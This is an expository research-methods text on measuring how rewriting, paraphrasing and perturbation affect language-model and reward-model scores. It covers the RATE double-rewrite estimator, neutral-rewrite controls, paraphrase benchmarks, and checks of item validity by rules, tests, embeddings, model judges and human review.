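The single-rewrite estimator compares an original text with its rewrite. RATE, the double-rewrite estimator, compares that rewrite with a rewrite of it. The second rewrite restores the attribute's original value but should keep the tidy spelling and layout from the first.

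The proof that this works needs two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's extra edits don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether it is adding the attribute or removing it, features such as spelling and layout, written ξ, end up with values from the same probability distribution. The second is that these features add to the reward separately from everything else:

R = A(w, z) + B(ξ)

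Here w is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and z stands for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. For a response that has the attribute, let ξ₁ be the spelling and layout after the first rewrite and ξ₂ after the second. The double-rewrite difference is then

[A(1, z) + B(ξ₂)] − [A(0, z) + B(ξ₁)] = A(1, z) − A(0, z) + [B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)]

Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the last bracket averages to zero. This leaves only the effect of the attribute, so the estimator is unbiased. If the rewards are also bounded, its typical error scales inversely with the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses halve it. The single-rewrite difference instead contains B(ξ₀) − B(ξ₁), where ξ₀ is the spelling and layout of the original, and this term need not average to zero.

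#### The typo example

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute that should not matter. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, and scrambled the letters in some words of only the reviews that did. One of these reviews begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer started with a vowel, it also corrected the typos. The second rewrite started with a vowel again ("It was great") but kept the correct spelling.

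| | Starts with a vowel, has typos | Starts with a consonant, no added typos |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Reward of the rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Reward of the rewrite of the rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Single-rewrite effect of a vowel | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Double-rewrite effect of a vowel | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In the first review, the single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if vowels lowered the reward. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither text it compares has typos. The naive comparison of the two originals would give −2.4.

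The second review shows that the method can also cancel unexpected changes. GPT-4o's first rewrite changed the opening words from "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", which alters the facts. The second rewrite kept the "ex-", so both texts that RATE compares contain it.

The single-rewrite estimator's error also depends on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting typos makes the effect look more negative when the original has the attribute and more positive when the original lacks it. These errors cancel in the average if both groups are the same size and have equally many typos, but not if typos are more common in one group. They don't cancel in a typical robustness test, which always compares an untouched original with a rewrite.

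### Planted correlations and real reward models

Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in the reviews that began with a vowel. As this share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

A second experiment used a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose output should hardly depend on length. From about 9,000 reviews, the researchers built datasets in which the share of long reviews among the positive ones ranged from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate closely followed this correlation. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness after the researchers introduced a correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect was unknown but should not have changed with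 the correlation, and the double-rewrite estimate was again the most stable. In two of the three experiments, a single rewrite removed most of the error. The second rewrite mattered most where GPT-4o had many typos to correct.

On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT developed one of the models to reduce the biases of an earlier one, including its length bias. RATE's estimates show less improvement than the naive method's, and suggest that the newer model may have started to penalise complexity.

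One of the paper's samples shows how this happens. A short answer explaining why it feels good to shake a limb after stretching scored 0.113. Its longer rewrite scored 0.127, and the shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.138. Extra length looks helpful when the longer rewrite is compared with the original (the single-rewrite effect, +0.013) but harmful when it is compared with the shortened rewrite (the double-rewrite effect, −0.011), because the rewriter's polish raised the score at both lengths. The appendix also lists eight randomly chosen answers with their scores. Their single-rewrite effect averages 0.019 and is positive every time, while their double-rewrite effect averages 0.002 and is negative three times. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect, but they agree with the main result.

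These comparisons have no known right answer, so a gap between the two methods doesn't prove that RATE is correct. The methods also measure slightly different things. Long answers written by people may contain more information, whereas GPT-4o can lengthen an answer by spelling out what it already says. RATE estimates the effect of length added the way GPT-4o adds it.

### Where the errors do not cancel

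The correction fails if the rewriter makes different extra edits in the two directions. Suppose it uses bullet points in half of its longer versions and a tenth of its shorter ones, and bullet points raise the reward by 1.0. The double-rewrite effect of length is then too high by 0.4. *RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to expect such differences. GPT-5-mini graded the quality of direct rewrites from 1 to 10, and the average was 9.38 for rewrites meant to add an attribute and 7.97 for those meant to remove one. This evidence is indirect, because a low grade may mean only that the rewriter left some of the attribute in.

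Unrequested edits can also build up with each rewrite. In one of the film reviews, GPT-4o corrected the first sentence and left dozens of typos in the rest. The second rewrite left them too, so their effect cancelled when the two rewrites were compared. But a rewriter that removed half of the remaining typos each time would make the second rewrite cleaner than the first. If the typos originally lowered the reward by 2.0 points, they would lower it by 1.0 after one rewrite and 0.5 after two, and RATE would produce a spurious effect of 0.5.

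Interactions break the second assumption. Suppose a friendly tone adds 1.0 to the reward in clean text but only 0.2 in text full of typos. The double rewrite gives 1.0 because it compares two clean texts. That figure is right for clean text, but a tester who cares about messages with typos needs the 0.2 figure.

The most serious failures occur when the rewriter cannot restore what it removed. One response in the helpfulness data lists five hit songs from the 2000s. The less helpful rewrite contains only the sentence "Here are some songs from the 2000s." GPT-4o then had to make this helpful again without seeing the original, and produced little more than a friendlier introduction, still with no list. The rewards were 0.102 for the original, 0.059 for the first rewrite and 0.068 for the second. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 with a single rewrite but 0.009 with a double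 rewrite, so the correction removed most of what was probably a real effect.

A tester can look for this problem by comparing each original with its second rewrite. The two have the same value of the attribute, so a large difference in score means that something else changed. That change may be harmless, such as corrected typos, or it may be the loss of a list of songs. Reading the items with the largest differences is a much better use of time than reading a random sample. The tester should also look for items where nothing changed. In another helpfulness sample, all three versions scored 0.15391 and have identical visible openings, so the rewriter may have copied the text.

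Making both versions from the same original avoids some of these difficulties. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of rewritten research papers, each rewriting model used the same unedited paper to produce versions in both directions for each of six rhetorical attributes. Each version goes through the rewriter only once, so errors can't build up, and neither version depends on information that the other has lost. However, the extra edits must still be alike in both directions.

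### A neutral rewrite as the control

RATE can't be applied directly to a test of wording, because a paraphrase has no opposite. A model given only the paraphrase cannot recover the original words. But the tester can still compare the paraphrase with a neutral rewrite, in which the same model writes the question out again with its wording intact, so that both texts have been through the rewriter. This design is an inference from RATE, not an established method for paraphrase tests.

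Suppose a model answers three versions of 1,000 questions:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 820 |
| Neutral rewrite | 835 |
| Paraphrase | 805 |

The paraphrase lowers the score by 1.5 points relative to the original and by 3 points relative to the neutral rewrite. The rewriter's tidying made the questions easier, which hid half of the loss in the comparison with the original. The same control could help show whether GPT-4o's tidying caused the higher scores on paraphrases in *Brittlebench*.

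The control accounts only for the extra edits that both versions share. A model told to keep the wording will probably copy more carefully than one free to rephrase, and may leave typos that a paraphrase would correct. The tester can measure this by adding typos, double spaces and odd line breaks to a hundred spare items and counting how many of these faults remain in each version. If the paraphrases remove 95% of the faults and the neutral rewrites only 40%, the control is too weak, and it is better to correct the spelling and layout of the originals first so that the rewriter has less to tidy.

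#### A published control for targeted edits

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses a related control for tests that change one fact in a prompt, such as a patient's gender. The researchers also paraphrase the original prompt without changing the gender, and compare how often each edit changes the model's answer. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Paraphrasing changed 14.1%, which is not significantly less. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

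The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the targeted edit does, because heavier paraphrasing can change more answers. When GPT-5.2 paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on whether the patient could manage at home in about 6% of cases. This rose to 14% when GPT-5.2 paraphrased 60% of the tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes in each prompt and ask for a paraphrase that changes about the same share. If none of 50 attempts matches that share, they use the closest one below it.

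They applied this control to MedPerturb, a benchmark on which earlier researchers had reported that gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for expressive language on the smaller of two Llama models. The analysis could easily have missed modest effects, because it used 100 patient descriptions and a strict correction for the number of tests. As a check, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answers changed in 87% and 96% of cases, so the method can detect a strong effect.

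A baseline of repeated samples from the same prompt cannot replace this control. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the targeted edits changed the output significantly more than resampling did, but 12 of those 14 differences were no longer significant when measured against the paraphrases.

The comparison with a paraphrase shows whether changing gender affects the model more than other edits of the same size, but it doesn't show that gender has no effect. Paraphrases can also shift the meaning of a medical description, as Yang and colleagues point out, and this makes the control stricter than it should be. When a rule swaps "he" for "she" and changes nothing else, a paraphrase may well introduce more incidental changes than the edit it is supposed to check.

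*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) comes closer to a pure placebo. It tests whether a model relies on the correct answer appearing in a passage by replacing that answer with a mask. The control masks a random stretch of the same length. Because both versions contain a mask, its general effect cancels, and only the content of the missing text differs.

### The paraphrasing pipelines of two benchmark studies

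Two studies paraphrased multiple-choice benchmarks with language models, and neither used a neutral rewrite. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 600 school science questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six benchmarks, with about 265,000 paraphrases.

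| | Navarro Carranza | Lunardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | Mistral 7B for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the reverse | GPT-4o mini for all models |
| Paraphrases per question | One | Five |
| Answer options | Unchanged | Same order, only the question reworded |
| Special instructions | Keep numbers, units and names; output only the question | Avoid negations; complete sentence fragments |
| Removal of artefacts | Strips quotation marks, bullets and prefixes | None described |
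| If the paraphraser fails | Up to three retries, then the original question | Leaves the question out (31 cases) |
| Result | Accuracy falls by 6 to 10 points | Accuracy falls for most models, ranking nearly unchanged |

Navarro Carranza's cleaning step removes what models add around the question they return, such as quotation marks, a bullet or an introduction like "Paraphrased question:". Any of these would give every perturbed item a marker that no original has. The pipeline then checks that the result is not empty, differs from the original and is at least 60% as long.

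This step cannot undo changes inside the question, such as corrected spelling. Length also has no upper limit, so a paraphrase that adds an explanation passes. If a question begins with a quotation, stripping the quotation marks introduces a new difference. Running the same cleaning code on the originals avoids this.

Reverting to the original question keeps the number of items constant but shrinks the measured effect. If 10% of the questions were reverted and accuracy fell by 7 points on the rest, the reported fall would be 6.3 points. A report should therefore state how many questions were reverted or give the result without them.

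Using a paraphraser from a different model family ensures that no model is tested on questions written in its own style. But each model is then tested on a different set of paraphrases. Mistral lost 10 points on the easier questions and Qwen lost 6, which could mean that Mistral is more fragile or that Qwen writes worse paraphrases. Testing both models on both sets would separate the two explanations. Navarro Carranza also inspected paraphrases and found that some added or left out information, despite the checks.

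Lunardi and colleagues' prompt asks for changes beyond wording. A question about which animal is not a mammal must be reworded without "not", which may make it easier or harder to read. The instruction to complete fragments is riskier, because many multiple-choice items are unfinished sentences that the correct option completes, such as "The organ that pumps blood is the". If the paraphraser finishes the sentence, the options no longer fit, and the new question may reveal the answer.

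To check the paraphrases, the researchers counted the distinct answers the models gave to each question as paraphrases were added one by one. The count rose in both the original and the reverse order, which they took as a sign that the meaning was intact. But the count can never fall as paraphrases are added, and paraphrases that changed the meaning would make it rise faster.

They also report that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, and conclude that the two are equivalent. Average accuracy on the originals was about 0.59, over a somewhat different selection of items. If rewording alone were the problem, the models should do better on some wordings than on the original and worse on others. Equal scores on the two sets of paraphrases, both lower than on the originals, are equally consistent with GPT-4o mini making every question harder in some way. The same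 pattern would appear if the models had memorised the originals. A neutral rewrite would help distinguish these explanations, since light tidying should disturb the recall of a memorised question less than a full paraphrase does.

### Rewritten claims and single inserted words

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to separating a requested change of style from the rewriter's general habits. The study tested whether 11 open models could tell if a table or figure supports a scientific claim. Each claim appeared once with its real evidence and once with an altered image that contradicted the claim. gpt-oss-120b rewrote the claims in five ways: correcting the grammar, improving the fluency, imitating the style of a conference, making the claim more impressive to reviewers, or making it more cautious. In two other versions,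 it inserted exactly one word, either a hedge such as "approximately" or a decorative word such as "noteworthy".

Most models' accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence did, especially after cautious rewriting. The researchers sampled ten answers per claim and used the share that were "support" as a probability. On claims that the evidence contradicts, this probability rose by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 11 models after cautious rewriting, 2.5 after inserting a single hedge and 1.0 after grammar correction. Few answers flipped, because most of these probabilities were already close to 0 or 1.

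Grammar correction can serve here as a neutral rewrite because the same model wrote both versions. Subtracting its effect leaves 4.9 points for the cautious tone. The subtraction matters more for some models. In gemma-4-31B, the cautious version raised the probability by 7.8 points and grammar correction raised it by 2.4, so nearly a third of the cautious version's effect may have come from rewriting in general.

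Cautious wording also changes what a claim asserts. "Roughly 30%" is compatible with more evidence than "30%", so there is some reason for a model to accept it more readily. A simple rule found a hedge next to a number, unit or comparison in 26% of the cautious rewrites. Excluding these rewrites reduced the shift for Qwen3-VL-8B on supported claims only from 6.2 to 5.5 points. Human judges said the meaning was intact in 82% of cases across four of the conditions, but the only hedged versions they saw were ones the rule had not flagged.

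Wu and colleagues repeated part of the study on one of the tested models with a second rewriter, Gemma-4-31B. Hedging produced similar shifts with both rewriters. Persuasive rewrites lowered the probability on contradicted claims by 2.1 points with the first rewriter but changed it by only 0.3 points with the second. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a tester who used only the first rewriter would have reported the 2.1 points as a general effect of persuasive style.

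### Choosing between a rule and a model

Rules make fewer incidental changes than a language model, but they can produce clumsy text, which is itself an incidental change. The choice between the two depends mainly on how much of the text has to change.

1. If a program can make the change and check it, use a rule. This covers names, numbers, the order of options and layout.
2. If the change needs judgement but affects only a few words, let the model choose the words and a program insert them. For the warfarin question, the model would return only the two synonyms, and the program would put them into the original text, leaving everything else byte-identical. If the model has to return the full text, as in the one-word insertions of Wu and colleagues, a program can delete the new word and compare the rest with the original.
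3. If most of the text has to change, as with tone or sentence structure, use a model and add a neutral rewrite. Both versions should come from the same model with the same settings, and from prompts that differ only in the requested change. All texts, including the originals, should go through the same cleaning code.
4. If the items naturally come with and without an attribute, and a rewriter can restore it after removing it, use the double rewrite. Sentiment and formality often qualify, but helpfulness and completeness usually don't.
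5. Before generating the full set, run about a hundred items through the neutral rewrite. If it changes the score by as much as the effect the test is meant to detect, look for a way to use the second option, even if this means testing a narrower change.
6. Repeat a part of the test with a rewriter from another model family.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) took the last step much further. To check that their main result didn't depend on surface wording, the researchers had 11 models paraphrase the same 120 paper titles and abstracts. The result changed only with the two models whose paraphrases had changed the meaning. If the researchers had used only one of those two, they could have mistaken a change of meaning for sensitivity to wording. A second rewriter can expose one model's peculiarities, but agreement between rewriters is limited evidence because they may share the habits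 that Abdulhai and colleagues found in all three of their models. The neutral rewrite is still needed to correct for those shared habits.

Reber and colleagues paid about 60 dollars to have each of 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice, so the extra neutral rewrites for a benchmark of 1,000 short questions would cost a few dollars at most. Running the tested models on them will usually cost more.

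## Checking that each perturbed item means what it should

A perturbed item is valid if its correct answer is the one the specification predicts. Invalid items can look like fragility. Suppose a model answers 90% of valid items correctly, and the paraphraser has accidentally changed the correct answer of 10% of the perturbed items. On those items a model that reads carefully gives the new answer, and the scoring program, which still has the old key, marks it wrong. Measured accuracy can then fall to 0.9 × 90%, or 81%, although the rewording has not made the model any worse. In general,

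measured accuracy = (1 − v) × a + v × b

where v is the share of invalid items, a is the accuracy on valid items, and b is the share of invalid items on which the model's answer matches the outdated key.

Invalid items lower the scores of accurate models most. With four answer options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a test with 10% invalid items lowers the score of a model with 98% accuracy by nearly ten points, but that of a model with 50% accuracy by only about three. A model that has memorised the originals and ignores the new text may lose no points, and so rank above a model that answers the new text correctly, because it keeps giving the old answer, which is still marked correct.

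If an edit meant to change the answer fails to do so, a model that correctly keeps its first answer looks as if it had overlooked the edit.

### Structural rules

The checks that take the least effort are rules that a program applies to the text. A rule can require a paraphrase to keep every number, unit and name, or require perturbed code to parse. However, these rules catch only the errors that their designer thought of. If a paraphraser turns "4 pens at 3 dollars each" into "4 pens for 3 dollars", both numbers are still there, but the correct answer falls from 12 dollars to 3.

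Rules for perturbing items automatically need checking too, even published ones. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 code transformations that 28 publications described as preserving a program's behaviour. They applied 39 of these, using implementations from four of the publications, to functions from Devign, a dataset of C and C++ code labelled as vulnerable or not. They then read up to 20 of the resulting functions for each transformation, and excluded 23 of the 39 transformations because at least one function behaved differently.

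One faulty transformation moved the definition of a variable into the loop that uses it. Here is a simple case:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += b[i];
```

After the change, the second loop refers to a variable that exists only inside the first:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += b[i];
```

Another transformation renamed variables but overlooked assembly code embedded in some of the functions.

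One bad function was enough to exclude a transformation, so although 23 of the 39 transformations were excluded, the share of broken functions may have been much smaller. Many of the transformations may have worked on the programs their developers wrote them for, since Hort and colleagues attribute several failures to unusual cases in the new dataset. The 16 that passed may still break some functions, because a transformation that breaks 14% of functions would produce 20 good ones in a row about 5% of the time. A tester who borrows a transformation should therefore check it again on the new data.

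### Running the tests

For code, the next check is to run it. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) used this check to build a benchmark of program pairs in *SCRBench*. They started with 420 short Python programs that came with tests, converted them to a canonical form and removed two duplicates. They applied sequences of one to five edits from a list of nine, five meant to preserve behaviour and four meant to change it. After every edit, the program had to differ from the previous version in its syntax tree and finish its tests within a time limit. It also had to pass all the tests if every edit so far was meant to preserve behaviour, and fail at least one otherwise. This produced 67,658 pairs.

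A failed test proves that two programs behave differently, but passing every test proves only that they agree on the inputs tested. If an edit changes `age >= 18` to `age > 18`, tests with ages 10 and 30 will still pass, and only a test with age 18 will reveal the change. Saghatchian and colleagues added a test for such an edge case to each of eight programs that lacked one. They acknowledge that only their labels for non-equivalent pairs are certain.

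Mutation testing, an established technique in software engineering, estimates what share of faults the tests miss. The tester plants small faults and counts how many the tests catch. If they catch 180 of 200, they miss at most 10%, since some of the other 20 may have had no effect on behaviour. If 5% of the supposedly harmless edits introduce a fault, about 0.5% of all edits would be both faulty and undetected. This assumes that accidental faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may be optimistic.

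For mathematics templates, the equivalent check is to recompute the answer from the new values. This confirms that the answer key fits the template's formula, but not that the story still describes that formula, so it would also miss "4 pens for 3 dollars".

### Embedding similarity

Testers can't check ordinary prose by running tests, so they often compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and rejects any rewrite that falls below a threshold.

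Much of the early evidence on such thresholds comes from adversarial attacks, programs that search for small edits that make a classifier fail. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that swap words for synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler already used similarity thresholds, but it still turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers had set 4 as the minimum, but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

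They then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds, 0.9 for the swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, but TextFooler's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, depending on the dataset. On film reviews it dropped from 86.6% to 10.6%. The success rate therefore depended heavily on the validity check, though the drop doesn't mean that more than 70% of the original attacks were invalid, because a strict threshold also removes good edits.

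Differences in checks can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Earlier publications had reported more successes for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but this was because TextFooler's checks were laxer. When Morris and colleagues gave both the same thresholds, GeneticAttack's search method was slightly more successful, whether the thresholds were lenient or strict.

Embedding similarity is least reliable when a small edit changes the meaning. "4 pens" and "5 pens" have similar embeddings, and so do two long sentences that differ by one "not". Lowering the similarity threshold lets more of these edits through, while raising it to 0.98 may reject legitimate paraphrases that change many words. A threshold chosen for single-word swaps in reviews therefore needs a new human check before it is used for paraphrases of exam questions.

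### Language models as judges

A language model can compare the two versions and report whether they mean the same thing. It can detect a changed number or a missing "not" that an embedding comparison might miss, but it also makes mistakes. Tran tested the perturbations in IBM's perturber library by having Llama 3.3 70B judge 313 pairs of original and perturbed text. The judge was a different, stronger model than the one that generated the library's rewrites, and it evaluated each pair three times.

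Tran also measured the edit distance of each pair, since a judge could score well by approving texts that hardly differ. The median was 0.13 for character edits and up to 0.52 for model rewrites. This check is useful only because edit distance carries different information from the judge's verdict (their rank correlation was −0.37). Embedding similarity correlated with the verdict at 0.57, so it would have been closer to a second judgment of meaning than to a measure of how much the surface text had changed.

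The test also had a negative control, a set of edits that do change the content, such as added instructions. The judge rated 15% of these as having the same meaning as the original, compared with 67% of the in-scope edits, which are meant to preserve it. The gap shows that the judge can tell the two groups apart, but not how often it is wrong. The rate was 100% for layout edits and 74% for word-level edits, but low for character edits and added personas. Without human labels, a low rate could mean either that the edits damaged the text or that the judge was too strict.

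The judge also shows signs of being too lenient. In one printed example, it accepted a change from "What is the capital of France" to a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". All 313 pairs came from six source texts, so the scores are weak evidence about other material. The exercise was still useful for the library because it exposed two defects in the perturbation code.

Judges can also lean heavily one way. Two benchmarks show this for code, because they asked models whether two programs behave identically and confirmed the answers with tests. One is the SCRBench set described above. The other is CETBench, from *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. The CETBench rows here cover pairs that started as the same program, which is close to what a validity judge sees:

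| Judge | Benchmark | Same behaviour, judged the same | Different behaviour, judged different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | CETBench | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | CETBench | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | CETBench | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | CETBench | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | SCRBench | 11.6% | 99.3% |

Mistral 7B and GPT-4.1-nano both have an overall accuracy of about 50% on these pairs, but they make opposite errors. If used to filter a test set, Mistral would keep almost every broken item, while GPT-4.1-nano would discard 88% of the good ones. When Saghatchian and colleagues removed a solved example with the answer "no" from the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano accepted 31% of the good pairs instead of 12%. Larger models can do much better on short programs, with Qwen3-235B reaching 99.7% overall accuracy.

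A judge may also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Mistral-Small-24B classified 94.7% of the SCRBench pairs correctly, but when the researchers told it that a pair differed and asked what kind of edit had caused the difference, it answered correctly only 54.4% of the time. Asking a judge to name the change it objects to makes its rejections easier to verify. Adding a second judge also helps, although two strong models can disagree considerably, as they did in the audit of clauses inserted into mathematics problems.

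### Human review

Human review is the most expensive check and usually the reference for the others, but people also make mistakes. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to label reviews as positive or negative, mixing unaltered reviews with ones that nine attacks had altered. The participants matched the original label on 71.86% of the altered reviews, and the researchers concluded that the attacks had changed how people understood the other 28.14%.

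That figure includes ordinary human error, because the participants matched the label on only 88.78% of the unaltered reviews. The gap of 16.9 points is better evidence of damage, but it isn't the share of invalid reviews either. Estimating that share requires the unaltered reviews as a baseline and an assumption about what the edits did. If the edits completely reversed the sentiment of the invalid reviews, readers with the same error rate would match the old label on 11.22% of them, and the invalid share would be 16.9/(88.78 − 11.22), or 22%. If the edits instead made those reviews so unclear that readers could only guess, the share would be 16.9/(88.78 − 50), or 44%.

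The damage varied widely between attacks. Participants matched the label on only 55.4% of the reviews altered by the attacks BAE and CLARE, but on 85.9% of TextFooler's, which is not significantly below the rate for unaltered reviews. This is consistent with TextFooler's low ratings in 2020, because those ratings were about meaning, and a clumsy synonym can change what a review means while leaving it clearly positive. People checking perturbed items should therefore answer each item as well as rate its similarity to the original. Likewise, ReCode's human ratings of perturbed code prompts don't replace running the code.

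Both studies also looked at edits that had already fooled a classifier. An edit that really reverses a review's sentiment is more likely to change the classifier's output, so a search for edits that change the output collects invalid items. Invalid items are also overrepresented among the flips in an ordinary perturbation test. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 original items right, and 100 of the perturbed versions are invalid, 90 of them made from items the model got right. If the perturbation breaks 40 of the 810 valid items that the model had right, and nearly all of the 90 invalid ones flip as well, about 130 items seem to show fragility, and about 70% of them are invalid.

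Reading the flips is therefore an efficient way to find bad items. But reviewers who know that the model failed on an item may look harder for flaws in it, so they should also review a random sample of unflipped items, without knowing which items flipped.

### Estimating the judge's error

No one can read 10,000 items carefully, but people can label a sample and use it to measure the judge. The sample must include items that the judge accepted and items that it rejected. Suppose a judge accepts 1,800 of 2,000 paraphrases, and people check 200 of the accepted ones and 100 of the rejected ones, chosen at random:

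| Judge's verdict | All items | Items people checked | Valid according to people | Estimated valid | Estimated invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,800 | 200 | 192 (96%) | 1,728 | 72 |
| Rejected | 200 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 60 | 140 |

The judge agrees with people on an estimated 93% of all items, but it accepted 72 of the 212 invalid ones, or about a third. The most important figure for the final test set is the share of accepted items that are invalid. This is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8% based on 200 checked items. At the upper end of that range, invalid items could lower the score of a model with 90% accuracy by up to seven points, so a measured drop of five points would be hard to interpret.

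Checking a larger sample of accepted items gives a more precise estimate of the share that are invalid. If reviewers find no invalid items among n, the true share is probably below 3/n, so showing that it is under 1% takes about 300 items, all found valid. The estimate depends on the labels being correct, so two people should label at least part of the sample independently.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that translate steps of mathematical reasoning into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A language model altered 12,784 valid steps to make them false, and a panel of three models judged that the alteration had worked in 97.8% of cases. Annotators then labelled 219 of the items and agreed with one of the judges, GPT-5.2, on 95.9% of them. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 rejected an alteration that the annotators accepted.

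Cornish and colleagues infer that the panel was too strict and that the true failure rate is, if anything, below 2.2%. That is plausible, but it depends on nine disagreements. In the other two, the judge made the dangerous error of approving an alteration that had not worked. Two cases in 219 are compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and about 3%.

### Perturbations meant to change the answer

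When an edit is supposed to change the answer, the old answer must be wrong for the edited item and the new answer must be right. A judge's verdict that the meaning changed is not enough to show this. In a benchmark on program equivalence, the new answer is "not equivalent", and one failed test establishes it.

CETBench matches each breaking edit with a harmless one of the same type. The harmless edits turn a `for` loop into a correct `while` loop or rename a variable everywhere, while the breaking edits update the `while` loop's counter wrongly or leave the old variable name in one place. The benchmark keeps a harmless edit only if the program still passes all its tests. It keeps a breaking edit only if the program now fails at least one test while the other program in the pair still passes all of its own.

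Tests confirm that the behaviour changed, but not that the change is hard to see. For example, a variable with its old name left in one place can be conspicuous. GPT-4o did well on these errors, so the researchers built another test set without renaming. For pairs that started as different programs with the same behaviour, GPT-4o recognised 65.5% of the broken ones in the new set, compared with 77.4% in the main set. Some of this difference may come from the programs themselves, since GPT-4o also judged more of the unperturbed pairs in the new set to be equivalent. A report should still give results for each type of edit, because one easy type can raise the average.

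SCRBench allows only one behaviour-changing edit in each sequence, because two might cancel each other out, and no one could tell which one caused a model's response. It also sets a time limit, because swapping plus and minus can make a loop count in the wrong direction and never end.

In mathematics, either a rule or a model can make the edit, and Cornish and colleagues released a version of their benchmark for each. A rule that replaces one number with another may produce a step that is still true. For example, changing the 5 to a 6 in "n is greater than 10, so n is greater than 5" leaves a valid step. A model can choose a change that matters, as Cornish and colleagues prompted theirs to do, but its edits need checking.

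Each altered step must be false because the benchmark counts a provable translation of it as a failure. In one case, a rule had changed 45 to 51, and a system called Kimina declared x a whole number instead of a real one. Since 3ˣ = 5 has no whole-number solution, no value of x could satisfy the assumptions, which made the false claim provable. If the altered step had still been true, a faithful translation would also have been provable, and the benchmark would have counted it as the same failure.

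### Discarding items without biasing the sample

Discarding invalid items can make the test set easier, because the items that fail a check are rarely a random selection. Long programs with nested loops, for example, are more likely to be transformed incorrectly and are also harder for the model.

Suppose a test has 800 simple programs, of which a model gets 95% right, and 200 complex ones, of which it gets 70% right. Its overall accuracy is 90%. The perturbation fails its validity check on 40 simple and 100 complex programs, which leaves 860:

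| Programs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 originals | 900 | 90.0% |
| Originals of the 860 valid items | 792 | 92.1% |
| Perturbed versions of the same 860 | 775 | 90.1% |

The perturbation seems to do no harm when the perturbed items are compared with all the originals, but when they are compared with only their own originals, there are 17 fewer correct answers, a drop of two points. So when a perturbed item is removed from the test, its original, its control version and any other version in the comparison must be removed too.

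Dropping whole pairs makes the comparison fair, but leaves fewer complex programs in the sample than before. If 7 of the 17 lost answers are on the 760 simple programs and 10 are on the 100 complex ones, the losses are 0.9% and 10%. Weighting these by the original mix of 80% simple and 20% complex programs gives an overall loss of 2.7 points instead of 2.0. This correction assumes the model would have lost answers at the same rate on the discarded complex programs as on the ones that were kept, so a report should also state how many programs of each kind were discarded.

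The same problem arises when a perturbation cannot change some items. Of the 16 transformations that Hort and colleagues kept, four applied to every function in their test data, and some applied to only three functions. The scores for a transformation that applies everywhere and one that applies to three functions are therefore measured on different sets of code.

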